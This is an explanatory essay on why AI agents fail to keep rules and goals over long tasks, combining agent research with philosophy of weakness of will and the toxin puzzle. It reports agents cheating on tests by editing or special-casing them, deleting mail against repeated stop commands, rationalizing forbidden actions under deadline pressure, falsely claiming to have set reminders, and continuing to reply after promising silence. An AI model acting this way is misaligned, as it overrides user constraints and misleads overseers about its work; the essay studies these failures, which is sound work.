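# Structural and Motivational Limits on Stable Agency in AI Agents

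## What it means for an AI agent to keep a commitment

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and change files, run programs, search the web and send messages. People give agents jobs that run for hours, usually with rules to follow as well as a goal. For example, a developer might ask for a bug fix but put one file off limits, or an office worker might ask for a tidier inbox but want to approve every deletion. Agents sometimes break these rules or drift from the goal, especially in long tasks and in tasks where keeping the rule would mean failing. The agent may have been unable to keep the rule because of how it was built, or it may have been able to keep it but pursued something else, and a developer who mistakes one cause for the other will fix the wrong thing.

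### How a language-model agent works

The core of the agent is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, at first by making the network predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, across a very large collection of writing. The finished model still takes in a text and returns probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Every token already in the text can influence every later prediction, as the primer *Context Engineering* notes, so even an ambiguous tool description can change the output.

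A model's context is the text it can read at a given moment, which includes the instructions, the conversation, tool results and the model's own earlier outputs. Because the weights ordinarily stay fixed while the agent works, the agent carries only this text from one step to the next, along with any files and notes it can reopen. After an hour, a rule from the first message may be one line among thousands.

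The network uses the context through attention. For each token, it computes how much weight to give each earlier token and mixes in information from them in that proportion. In the standard design the weights add up to one, so the more weight other text receives, the less is left for a rule. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* explains that the number of relations between tokens also grows with the square of the length, so a hundred times more text means ten thousand times more pairs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes of a finite "attention budget" and describes a gradual loss of precision in long contexts rather than a sudden collapse.

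Many current models also write out reasoning before they act. This reasoning becomes part of the context and influences the tokens that follow, though it may not reflect what produced the choice.

The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. In each round, called a step, the scaffold sends the context to the model, looks for a tool call in the output, executes it and appends the result. The scaffold must also keep the context within a maximum size. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, compaction. At around 90 to 95 percent of the limit, the scaffold has a model summarise the work so far, discards the old context and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives whatever the summary leaves out.

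In post-training, developers refine an already trained model for particular kinds of task. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international report of that name, capability gains come increasingly from this stage. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, makes outputs that score well on some check more likely. For a coding agent, the check is often whether the finished program passes its tests. *OPRD* (2026), which presents a training method for coding agents, notes that such a final check gives little guidance on whether the agent kept the user's constraints along the way. An agent could therefore learn to finish tasks much more thoroughly than it learns to respect those constraints.

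### Commitments, pressure and stable agency

A commitment is a rule or goal meant to govern an agent's later actions until the agent fulfils it or someone revokes or updates it. A user can assign it, or the agent can adopt it, for instance by writing a plan. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, set four conditions for a standing rule of this kind: it stays active across turns, it is separable from the immediate request, some response satisfies it at every turn, and it binds only until the user changes or withdraws it. For example, an instruction to suggest only Spanish restaurants for the rest of a search is a commitment, whereas a single request for a Spanish restaurant ends with the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, offer a test for what they call side constraints: removing the rule leaves the task the same but makes different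 behaviour acceptable.

Pressure is anything that makes a commitment harder to keep or increases what the agent gives up by keeping it. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) sort its sources into scarce resources (time, steps, money), friction in the environment (failing tools, missing information, rules too rigid for the situation) and social inducement (urgency, pleading, a tempting but unauthorised shortcut). A long context is another source, even when nobody is urging the agent to do anything.

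Stable agency is the capacity to keep acting on one's commitments over time and under pressure, while still revising them for good reasons. Dropping an instruction that still applies and following one that has been withdrawn are equally failures of stable agency. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) measured both failures in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, over dialogues in which scripted users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules. The model followed 89 percent of the active rules at the first turn and 65 percent at the eighth. On 11 percent of the turns after a change, it still followed rules that the user had withdrawn.

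### The forbidden file

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a billing program and tells it never to edit schema.sql, the file that defines the database, because another team owns it. For 59 steps the agent reads code, changes other files and runs the tests, but one test keeps failing. At step 60 the agent edits schema.sql, the test passes, and the agent reports success. The log records the edit, but at least four explanations for it are possible.

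The agent may have lost the rule. For example, the scaffold may have compacted the context at step 45 into a summary that kept the bug, the changed files and the next steps but dropped the warning. The model would then have been working from a text without the rule. Something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on aligning AI systems with human intentions. By her account, which the developer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, she told an agent to suggest deletions in her inbox and wait for her approval, but the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and the agent lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also reports that the agent kept trying to delete mail despite repeated commands to stop, which the loss of the original instruction does not explain.

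Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case as an experiment with 100 sessions. Their agent never deleted mail without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the constraint. Storing the constraint outside the summary and restoring it after each compaction would prevent failures caused by this loss. But when the user restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions. The constraint was in its context each time, so its loss cannot explain every failure.

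Perhaps the agent remembered the rule but did not apply it. The warning is still in the context at step 60, and the agent could recite it if asked, which researchers do test. But its output follows more recent cues, such as a failing test or an error message that names schema.sql. *ContextCov* (2026) treats such violations of sufficiently specific rules as a cause of trouble in their own right, and proposes turning developers' written instructions into executable checks. Some evidence suggests that these lapses become more likely over a session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), the odds that a coding agent complied with an instruction fell by about 5.6 percent with each additional function it wrote, though the decline was uneven and appeared in only two of the three tasks with several functions. A reminder just before the edit would have saved the file,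 and training that makes agents follow rules without reminders might have saved it too.

A third possibility is that the agent considered the rule but gave more weight to finishing the task. The telltale sign is rationalization, in which the agent acknowledges a rule and then justifies breaking it. Jiang and Tang describe an agent under a strict ban on air travel whose user had to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning. It searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the options were the same but the trip wasn't urgent, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route existed, so it was able to keep the rule, at least in that example. If this explanation is right, lifting the deadline or giving the agent an acceptable way to stop and report failure would have prevented the edit to schema.sql, but a reminder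 of the rule probably would not have.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is the closest experiment to the file example. It gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so they could pass only by cheating, and told them in capital letters not to modify the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of one set of realistic multi-file tasks. On the same set, the Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, despite the instruction. Giving agents the option to stop and flag the task for a human cut the cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models are better at following the literal rule against modifying tests. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a single-author preprint that used simpler tasks, found that no cheating run by a Claude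 5.5 model left an edited test. It also found that adding one sentence against special-casing the tests cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's cheats from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks.

Finally, the agent may have misread the rule as not covering the case. For example, it may have taken "edit" to mean changing existing definitions, and so thought it could add a column. The fix is a clearer instruction. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) reports an example from a study of goal drift, the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its assigned goal. The agents managed a simulated stock portfolio, and some took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. GPT-5-mini fell short of its goal until the prompt stated that the whole budget, including shares already held, had to serve that goal. The paper leaves open whether such lapses come from honest uncertainty or from a biased reading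 that suits what the model already tends to prefer. If the reading was biased, the case looks much more like outweighing, and the clearer wording helped by removing an excuse.

### Motives and abilities share the same weights

A structural limit is a cause of failure that remains no matter how strongly the agent is disposed to keep the commitment. Losing the rule and failing to apply it both fit this definition. A motivational limit lies in what the agent is disposed to pursue. The agent could have kept the commitment, but another goal outweighed it. An honest misreading fits neither term well, since the fault may lie in the developer's wording.

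A trained network has no separate part for motives. Post-training that rewards passing tests changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of databases. A strong tendency to finish tasks and a weak tendency to look back at the warning in the first message are both facts about the network's structure. Someone who traced the exact computation behind the edit at step 60 would still have to decide whether to call it a preference or a defect.

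The distinction between structural and motivational limits has to rest on which intervention repairs the failure. The limit was structural if the failure disappears when only the agent's access to the rule improves, and motivational if it disappears when the stakes change but access does not. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) applies the same logic to failures in dialogue. Its experiments compare memory loss, weak reasoning and premature commitment to an early assumption as possible causes, then test whether explicitly rolling back the assumption helps.

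A repair can work without revealing the cause of the problem. Making schema.sql read-only stops the edit under all four explanations, so it is a good safeguard but does not help tell them apart. The agent's next action is more informative. In *ImpossibleBench*, read-only tests blocked the edits but did not eliminate other ways of cheating, such as code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer. The effect of rewriting a prompt is also hard to interpret, because a rewrite changes several things at once. On one set of simpler tasks, GPT-5 cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the prompt merely forbade modifying the tests, and 1 percent of the time when a longer prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. GPT-5 was evidently able to refrain, but the results do not show whether the longer wording corrected a misunderstanding or made stopping an acceptable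 outcome.

How much correction an agent needs after a violation may help show why it broke the rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), the model Kimi complied again after a neutral follow-up question in 62 percent of cases, but in only 20 percent when an employee's pressure about costs had led to the violation. The two groups of violations looked alike from outside. Inferring a motive from such patterns raises a formal problem, because different combinations of goals and abilities can produce the same behavior.

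### Three places for a structural limit

A structural limit may lie in the scaffold, in the network design or in learned control, and it matters a great deal which.

Scaffold limits are the easiest to demonstrate. Salle and colleagues used a benchmark whose instructions contain three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of them, and about two were missing by the tenth compaction. In real coding sessions, instructions about how to work and what to leave alone disappeared around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. "Never edit schema.sql" is an instruction of the first kind. Nothing in the network makes this loss unavoidable. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ordinary compaction preserved 17 percent of the constraints they planted. Their tool, which stores constraints separately and appends them to the summary, preserved over 90 percent without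 changing the model.

The available tools also matter. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 in one open-source scaffold altered documentation text it should have left alone in half of the code-writing tasks. They call such lapses failures of action control that better prompting would not fix, and report that their kit cut misbehaviour by 52 percent in one scaffold and 32 percent in another. But the kit combines new tools with written guidelines, so these figures do not show that the tools caused the reduction.

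Models perform worse in long contexts partly because, according to Anthropic, they get less practice in training with dependencies that span a very long text. More practice could change that, so the weaker performance does not establish a limit of the network design. Such a limit would follow from the architecture itself, for instance from the way attention is divided over everything in the context.

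Learned control is the trained ability to keep applying a remembered rule despite competing cues, and it can differ between models of the same network design. Varshney and Yadav next trained Llama-3.1-8B to write out the current list of rules, including the withdrawn ones, before each answer. The model then got the list exactly right on 92 percent of turns with familiar kinds of rule, but its rate of following withdrawn rules rose from 11 percent to 26 percent. It could track the rules and still not obey them. A further training run of only 59 update steps, which contrasted the model's own lapses with its own correct answers, brought the rate down to 4 percent. On a test that included unfamiliar kinds of rule, the improvement was smaller, from 13 percent in the original model to 9 percent, and the training somewhat reduced the model's performance on other instruction-following tests.

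The underlying network design stayed the same throughout, so the defects that training removed were not limits of that design. It is much less safe to conclude that a defect is a limit of the design because it survives training. If Varshney and Yadav had stopped after the first round of training, the stubborn errors could easily have passed for a flaw in the architecture. *OPRD* also relies on training to correct such defects. Its teacher model receives reminders of the constraints, and a student model learns to behave as the teacher does without them. The differences between existing models also count against a single verdict on all language models. Zhu and Yuan tested seven, and the share of answers that satisfied both the request and the standing rule ranged from 62 to 100 percent.

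The remedies differ greatly in how much work they take. A developer can write a clearer instruction in a minute and change a scaffold without retraining the model. Further training on values, meaning what the agent should rank above finishing the task, requires access to the weights and examples of the right choice. Changing the architecture requires training a new model from scratch. None of these remedies can replace another. Training on values can't restore a line that a summary has deleted, and repeating a rule may do little for an agent that remembers it and overrides it. When Jiang and Tang stated the constraints prominently and repeatedly to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the share of constraints it satisfied fell by 17 percentage points under pressure, the same drop as without the repetition.

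## How philosophers explain broken resolutions

People also break commitments that they remember, and philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about how this happens. Suppose a smoker decides on Sunday that tonight's cigarette will be her last. On Monday morning she remembers the decision, has heard no new argument for smoking, and lights up anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether she stopped believing that quitting was best or still believed it and acted against it. They also disagree about whether she lacked some ability or wanted the cigarette more.

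### Acting against one's better judgment

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says that no one who knows, or even believes, that a better course is open will carry on with a worse one. If so, people who seem to give in to temptation are mistaken about what is best. Socrates compares pleasures to objects, which look bigger up close. The smoker misjudges the size of the pleasure in front of her and needs a better way of measuring pleasures.

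R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out. In his view, the judgment "I ought to do this" serves to guide conduct, so it must answer the question "What shall I do?" Only a command to oneself, "Let me do this", answers that question, and anyone who sincerely accepts such a command carries it out if they can. So a person who fails to act either couldn't act or didn't really hold the judgment. Hare's example of inability is Medea, whom he considered helpless before her own passions. A person who says "I ought to" without really holding the judgment is only reporting what most people would say.

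J. L. Austin described a case that seems to fit neither. A college serves an ice-cream dessert with one portion for each diner, and he takes two, perhaps against his principles. He does it calmly, without snatching or losing control of himself. This looks like akrasia, or weakness of will in the traditional sense: acting freely against one's own judgment of what is best. (The term has since reached AI research, in a test of language models called the Akrasia Benchmark.)

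Donald Davidson was certain that such actions occur, and in a paper of 1970 he tried to show how they could. By his definition, a person acts akratically in doing b if she does b intentionally, believes that an alternative a is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, a would be better. The difficulty is that two plausible principles seem to rule this out:

- If a person wants to do a more than b, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do a if she does either of them intentionally.
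- If a person judges that a would be better than b, then she wants to do a more than b.

Davidson kept both principles by distinguishing judgments that are relative to reasons from unconditional ones. A smoker can accept both "given the risk to my health, not smoking is better" and "given the pleasure, smoking is better" without contradicting herself, because each judgment is relative to a different reason. She can also weigh all her reasons and judge that, given everything she considers relevant, not smoking is better, but that judgment is still relative to a set of reasons. Davidson's second principle applies only to the unconditional judgment "not smoking is better", which the akratic smoker doesn't make. She resembles a detective who sees that the evidence as a whole points to one suspect but hasn't yet concluded that he is guilty.

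So she doesn't contradict herself, but Davidson still thought her irrational. She breaks what he called the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best given all their available reasons. The pleasure gives her a reason to smoke, but by her own judgment she has no good reason to smoke rather than refrain.

Many later philosophers think that Davidson explained the wrong case. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. Sam tells a friend outright that it would be best to abstain, but goes on drinking, and nothing suggests that his judgment was only conditional. If a case like this is possible, at least one of Davidson's two principles is false. Alfred Mele rejects the principle that links judging to wanting. He argues that how strongly a desire moves someone may not match how highly she rates its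 object, for example because the reward is close at hand. This allows for Sam's case, but the further a person's motives stray from her judgment, the more she looks like someone driven by an alien force, and the harder it is to call her action free.

Acting against one's judgment is sometimes the better option. Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but fails to do it. Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, a chemistry student who believes that she should finish her doctorate, ignores growing evidence that it doesn't suit her, and one day quits on impulse. Arpaly argues that Emily acts rationally, because her reasons on the whole favour quitting. Traditionalists reply that her reasoning is still faulty, since she ignored her own conclusion. Both sides can accept that her conclusion was wrong, so a person who always acted on her judgments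 would sometimes do worse than one who didn't.

### Plans that settle a question

None of this gives the smoker's Sunday decision a role of its own. Davidson's definition would fit her equally well if she had never decided anything and merely thought, as she lit up, that she shouldn't. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gave decisions a central place. It argued that an intention is a third kind of mental state, distinct from the beliefs and desires by which many philosophers had tried to explain all action, and that its role is to settle a question. For example, a traveller who has decided on the Tuesday train stops comparing trains, books a hotel for Tuesday night and tells a friend when to meet her. Her plans and her friend's now depend on the decision, and if she reopened it whenever she thought of another train, she would lose most of the benefit of having decided.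 An intention therefore resists reconsideration, though she should still think again if the railway cancels the train.

Richard Holton applied this idea to temptation. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* he defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat contrary inclinations that the person expects to have. Someone who drops a plan to eat at one restaurant because another now appeals to her is fickle, but if she drops a resolution because of the very desire it was meant to defeat, she is open to the more serious charge of weakness of will.

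Weakness of will in this sense differs from akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment. Holton imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but has never intended to. He is akratic, but he isn't weak-willed, because he has no resolution to break. Weakness of will without akrasia matters more in practice, because temptation often changes the judgment as well. By Monday morning the smoker may sincerely think that one more cigarette is best. If she then smokes it, she isn't akratic, but she has still given up her resolution too easily.

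"Too easily" is essential to the definition. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Holton's later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, quotes his definition of weakness of will as the "unreasonable revision" of a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat. Suppose someone resolves, out of curiosity, to go without water for two days, and after one day the thirst is far worse than she expected. Drinking would not be weak-willed, and carrying on would be stubborn. It is also not weak-willed to drop a resolution after becoming convinced that it rested on a false belief, even if the new conviction is itself unreasonable. Holton makes one exception, for a conviction that is only a rationalization produced by the temptation. This exception is hard to apply because a person who has rationalized dropping a resolution can sound just like one who has learned something.

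Holton at first also claimed that revising a resolution too readily is what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will, and that akrasia is a philosophers' invention. He withdrew this claim as rash in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, written with Joshua May, but kept the distinction between the two. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) draws on Aristotle to argue that akrasia is the central failure of agency, and that a broken resolution is a failed attempt to deal with it. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, discusses people who show strength of will in acting against their best judgment, as someone might who grimly keeps to a training plan that she now thinks is bad for her.

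### Willpower as a separate ability

Holton considers three explanations of how people keep resolutions even though later desires can so easily overcome them. The simplest is that people act on their strongest desire, so a smoker who quits must want to quit, or want to be a resolute person, more than she wants the cigarette. The second is that people act on whichever desire or intention is strongest. Holton defends the third, that what people do also depends on willpower, a separate faculty that they can use, exhaust and train.

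Holton thinks that willpower works mainly by blocking reconsideration. Reconsidering a resolution means suspending it while looking at the question afresh, and under strong temptation people usually end up changing it. But a smoker who has resolved to quit can't simply put the resolution out of her mind, because she has to notice when her hand reaches for the packet. She needs what Holton calls rehearsal, which is remembering the resolution, and perhaps the reasons for it, without treating the question as open. Rehearsal is risky too, because some experiments found that thinking about the benefits of holding out made people more likely to give in, at least when the rewards for giving in and holding out were of similar size.

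Walter Mischel's experiments with young children fit this account. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to return and get two. Children who could see either reward did far worse than those who could see neither, though Mischel had expected that seeing the reward for waiting would help. The children who held out sometimes quietly repeated their intention, but mostly they distracted themselves by singing, covering their eyes or, in one case, napping. Holton suggests that the sight of a cookie prompted those who gave in to reconsider.

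Recovering alcoholics relapse more often when they are tired, anxious or depressed, and these states weaken people's other resolutions as well. In experiments on ego depletion, people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on a set of puzzles, and people who had suppressed their emotions during a film let go of a handgrip sooner. Holton argues that these effects are evidence for a separate faculty, because a single tired faculty explains them more simply than a change in each individual desire or resolution.

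Since Holton wrote, large replications across many laboratories have found little or no depletion effect, so this evidence is weaker than it looked then. Holton warned that the findings were recent and open to other interpretations, and that they did not support his idea that willpower blocks reconsideration. Unlike the distinction between remembering a resolution and reopening it, the comparison with a muscle depends largely on the depletion experiments.

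### Willpower as bargaining

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, explains the same struggles without a separate faculty. Ainslie (2005), in *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, contrasts his theory with conventional ones, in which something like an ego values the future consistently and discounts every reward by a constant rate for each day of delay. In Ainslie's theory the discounting is hyperbolic. The present value V of a reward of size A after a delay D is

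V = A / (1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply the value falls with delay. Suppose that k is 1 per day, and that a person can have either 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 13. The values change as the days pass:

| Seen from | 50 on day 10 | 100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 |
| Day 8 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| Day 9 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/5 = 20 |
| Day 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

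Until day 8 she prefers to wait for the larger reward, and after that she prefers the smaller one. The rewards, the formula and k stay the same throughout, so her preference reverses with no change in her values. Discounting at a constant rate would never produce this reversal. If every reward lost 10 percent of its value per day of delay, the later reward would always be worth 1.46 times as much as the earlier one, whether she compared them on day 0 or day 10.

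On this account, the person on day 0 and the same person on day 10 have partly conflicting interests, and neither controls her choices for long. A review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the will in his theory as a bargaining situation among interests that dominate at different times. These interests can cooperate if the person treats each choice as a precedent. Suppose she will face the same choice four times, ten days apart, and believes that whatever she does now she will do every time. On day 9, if she considers only the first choice, the smaller reward is worth 25 to her and the larger one 20. Over all four choices, however, the larger rewards total 33.5 and the smaller ones 33.0. By day 10, when the first small reward is immediately available, she would need to see about 200 further choices at stake for waiting to be worth more. The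 bargain is therefore much easier to make shortly before the temptation arrives.

In Holton's reconstruction, the bargain depends on the smoker believing that she will quit for good if she refuses this cigarette and never quit if she smokes it. He doubts that a reasonable person would believe either. Refusing the first cigarette is easy and is little evidence that she will still be refusing in the second week, and many people quit only after several failed attempts.

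His main objection is that keeping a resolution feels like an effort, not like the victory of one desire over another. 

But a close contest between desires might feel like effort too. Holton admits that choosing from an attractive menu can be a struggle, though he thinks it is a different kind. Introspection alone is unlikely to settle the matter.

### The toxin puzzle

The smoker still has a reason to keep her resolution on Monday, since quitting will benefit her later. The right choice is less clear when a person has already received the whole benefit of a plan before carrying it out. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, you receive the money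 in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You may then change your mind and keep it.

The million is harder to win than it looks. If you plan to change your mind in the morning, then at midnight you don't intend to drink. You might decide that you will drink it, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness, but you know in advance that by the afternoon the money will be in the bank and drinking can't affect it. The contract also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

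Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever they like, because reasons for acting constrain intention much as evidence constrains belief. In his example, you have a million reasons to intend to drink a toxin but no reason to drink it. Morauta (2010) defends the idea that there can be reasons to intend an action that are not reasons to do it. Even so, someone with such a reason may be unable to form the intention. According to Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers still disagree about which constraint prevents it.

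David Gauthier thought that a rational person could form the intention to drink and would then drink. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) asks what way of deliberating serves the aim that one's life go as well as possible. In a passage quoted in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff, 2022), he allows a person to make a commitment and afterwards consider only actions compatible with it, provided she expects her life to go better than if she had made no commitment at all. If the million is worth 100 and the day of illness minus 10, drinking after the payment leaves you with 90 and never having formed the intention leaves you with 0, so the commitment passes his test. The outcome worth 100, taking the money and not drinking, isn't available to someone who sincerely commits herself.

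Edward McClennen reached a similar position in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he defended "resolute choice." A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best overall and carries it out, even when she would have chosen differently without it. A more cautious chooser predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans she expects to follow, so in the toxin case she never gets the million.

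Critics reply that a pointless act doesn't become rational because it is part of a good plan. Bratman accepted that intentions should be stable, but he thought it irrational to drink the toxin once you have the money. He thought this case differed from ordinary temptation because a smoker who gives in will later regret it, while someone who takes the million and pours the toxin away will not. He also objected to bootstrapping, the idea that a person could create a reason to do something merely by intending to do it. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele, 1996) criticised both Gauthier's and McClennen's solutions.

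Parfit (2001) attacked Gauthier's condition with an example. You have made yourself into someone who ignores threats, and this disposition once saved your life. Now someone threatens to blow you to pieces unless you hand over a coconut. Without the disposition you would already be dead, so your life has gone better with it, and by Gauthier's condition you should still keep the coconut and die. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, because under his condition, past benefits can justify any smaller future loss, however pointless.

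Holton distinguishes reconsidering an intention from revising it. He thinks that if you reopen the question once you have the money, the rational choice is not to drink. It is less clear whether you should reopen it. The intention has served its purpose, which is a reason to reconsider, but the resolution was meant to defeat the desire to avoid the illness. You need to already have a habit of not reopening such questions, because deciding whether to reconsider is itself reconsidering. In a one-off case, nobody has had reason to develop that habit.

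The habit of carrying out plans is much more useful when people agree to exchange favours. Suppose you help me today because I have agreed to help you tomorrow. By tomorrow I have what I wanted, and from a purely selfish point of view I would do better not to help you. But if you could foresee that, you would not have helped me, and we would both be worse off. People who keep such agreements without recalculating can rely on each other for help. It can therefore be rational to have a settled habit of carrying out plans whose original reason has passed, even if a fresh calculation would sometimes favour stopping. The habit should still give way when something far more important comes up, or when keeping the agreement turns out to be seriously wrong.

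### Defects of capacity and defects of motive

Socrates thinks the smoker's motives are sound, because she pursues what seems best to her, but that she can't measure near and distant goods correctly. Hare also allows for inability, but only in someone like Medea, who truly can't resist. In his view, anyone else who breaks a rule she professes never fully held it, so the fault is in what she values.

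Davidson's akratic agent believes she is free to do the better thing, so the defect lies in her practical reasoning rather than in her ability to act. It occurs between weighing her reasons and drawing the conclusion, which makes it hard to classify as structural or motivational. If she can't draw the conclusion, she lacks a capacity and the limit is structural, but if her desire for a cigarette stops her, the limit is motivational. Mele's version is more clearly motivational, because a desire has more force than the agent thinks it deserves.

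Bratman's theory holds that keeping a resolution also takes the capacity to treat a settled question as settled, which doesn't depend on the strength of any desire. A person without this capacity would abandon plans even when nothing tempted her. Ainslie's theory explains broken resolutions by motive, because the closer reward outweighs the later one at the moment of choice. A person can counter this by treating one cigarette as a precedent for hundreds, which changes what seems to be at stake. But seeing the choices as a series may itself take some skill, so resisting temptation may still depend partly on capacity.

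Holton needs both kinds of defect to explain broken resolutions. A young child may not have acquired willpower, and stress or brain damage may take it away. But he thinks most people give in before their willpower runs out, because the effort has become unpleasant. He compares them to the handgrip volunteers, who felt they could go no further but would probably have held on a few seconds longer for a large sum of money. By contrast, an athlete whose muscles had failed would drop the bar however much money was offered.

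Kavka's puzzle complicates this test. A million dollars is already on offer, and raising it to ten million would not help you form the intention to drink the toxin. That looks like an inability by the handgrip test. Yet you are able to drink the toxin, and you would form the intention at once if drinking it brought you any benefit. You can't form the intention because you have no reason to carry it out.

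## What tools, memory and attention let an agent hold on to

A chatbot without a scheduler can't remind someone tomorrow that the rent is due, because its software runs the model only when the user sends a message. No reward would change that, so by the handgrip test this is an inability, and it comes from the scaffold. The cause is much harder to find when an agent breaks a rule that is still in its context, because the network's design, its training and the surrounding text all influence what it writes next.

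### Promises an agent has no means to keep

Chatbots often promise the reminder anyway. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. A promise is feasible if some sequence of steps available to the agent would perform the action when the promised time or event arrives. This depends on the agent's tools and on whether its deployment lets it act after its turn ends, schedule later actions, keep memories between conversations, and hand work to people. Anyone who knows these facts can recognise an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it.

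An agent makes an empty promise when it has no tool for the action (offering to email a summary without access to email), won't be running at the promised time, or depends on someone it can't instruct ("a colleague will call you back"). Tang and colleagues also count two related failures. In a false action claim, the agent says it has set a reminder when it hasn't. In an unanchored promise, the agent has a scheduler and promises to set a reminder but never calls the tool.

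They asked four small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to handle 293 requests to send reminders, report when a build finished, call back, deliver something later or remember something for next time. In the barest setup, the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, and 45.9 percent of their responses failed. Most of the failures were empty commitments, but 8.7 percent of all responses claimed an action that never happened. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did far better in a separate run.

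| Responses that failed (%) | No tools, nothing stated | No tools, limits stated | Scheduler, nothing stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 60 | 25 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 30 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35 | 24 | 15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 2 | 3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the responses, including its own, so its low rate needs an independent check. The rates for the smaller models are probably too high. When two people labelled a sample, they agreed with only 69 percent of the failures the automatic checker had flagged, and without the disputed cases the overall rate would be at least 31.5 percent. The failure rate also depended on the source of the requests, at 26 percent for those taken from recordings of voice-assistant users and 52 percent for those the researchers wrote from templates. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, where few people asked chatbots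 to do anything later, the checker found only 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, and most of those were false alarms.

Adding a tool removed only the failures that the tool covered. Without tools, 55 percent of the promises failed because the agent would not be running at the right time. With a scheduler, that share fell to 0.2 percent, but the models still promised to send emails and keep memories when they could do neither. The improvement required no change to the model, which is good evidence of a limit in the scaffold.

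The scaffold doesn't explain why a model makes a promise it can't keep. A short paragraph telling the models that they couldn't act between messages or remember past conversations cut the failure rate from 45.9 to 25.0 percent. Nearly half of the failures seem to have come from the models not knowing these limits. In most of the remaining cases, the model had this information in its context and still made the promise.

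When a scheduler was available, the same paragraph made no difference to the failure rate. About 8 percent of the promises that needed a call still lacked one, even excluding replies that mainly asked for a missing detail such as the time. Gemma made no unanchored promises, while Llama and Ministral left almost one in ten without a call. A stricter instruction, to call the tool now or say plainly that the task was impossible, didn't reduce unanchored promises either, and it made the models refuse more reminders that they could have set.

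Llama's results suggest that the same readiness to say yes can make an agent useful when it can do what it agrees to and misleading when it can't. Without tools, half of Llama's responses failed. With a scheduler, it called the tool in 77 percent of responses, while the other three small models did so in fewer than half.

### An agent that announced its silence

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a similar promise in a live deployment. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to provoke failures in agents that had email, files and accounts on the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Ash had published a report that named six researchers without asking them, and one of them, Alex, complained in a public channel. Alex rejected each remedy as too small, so Ash offered larger ones and eventually agreed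 to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied each time someone new addressed it.

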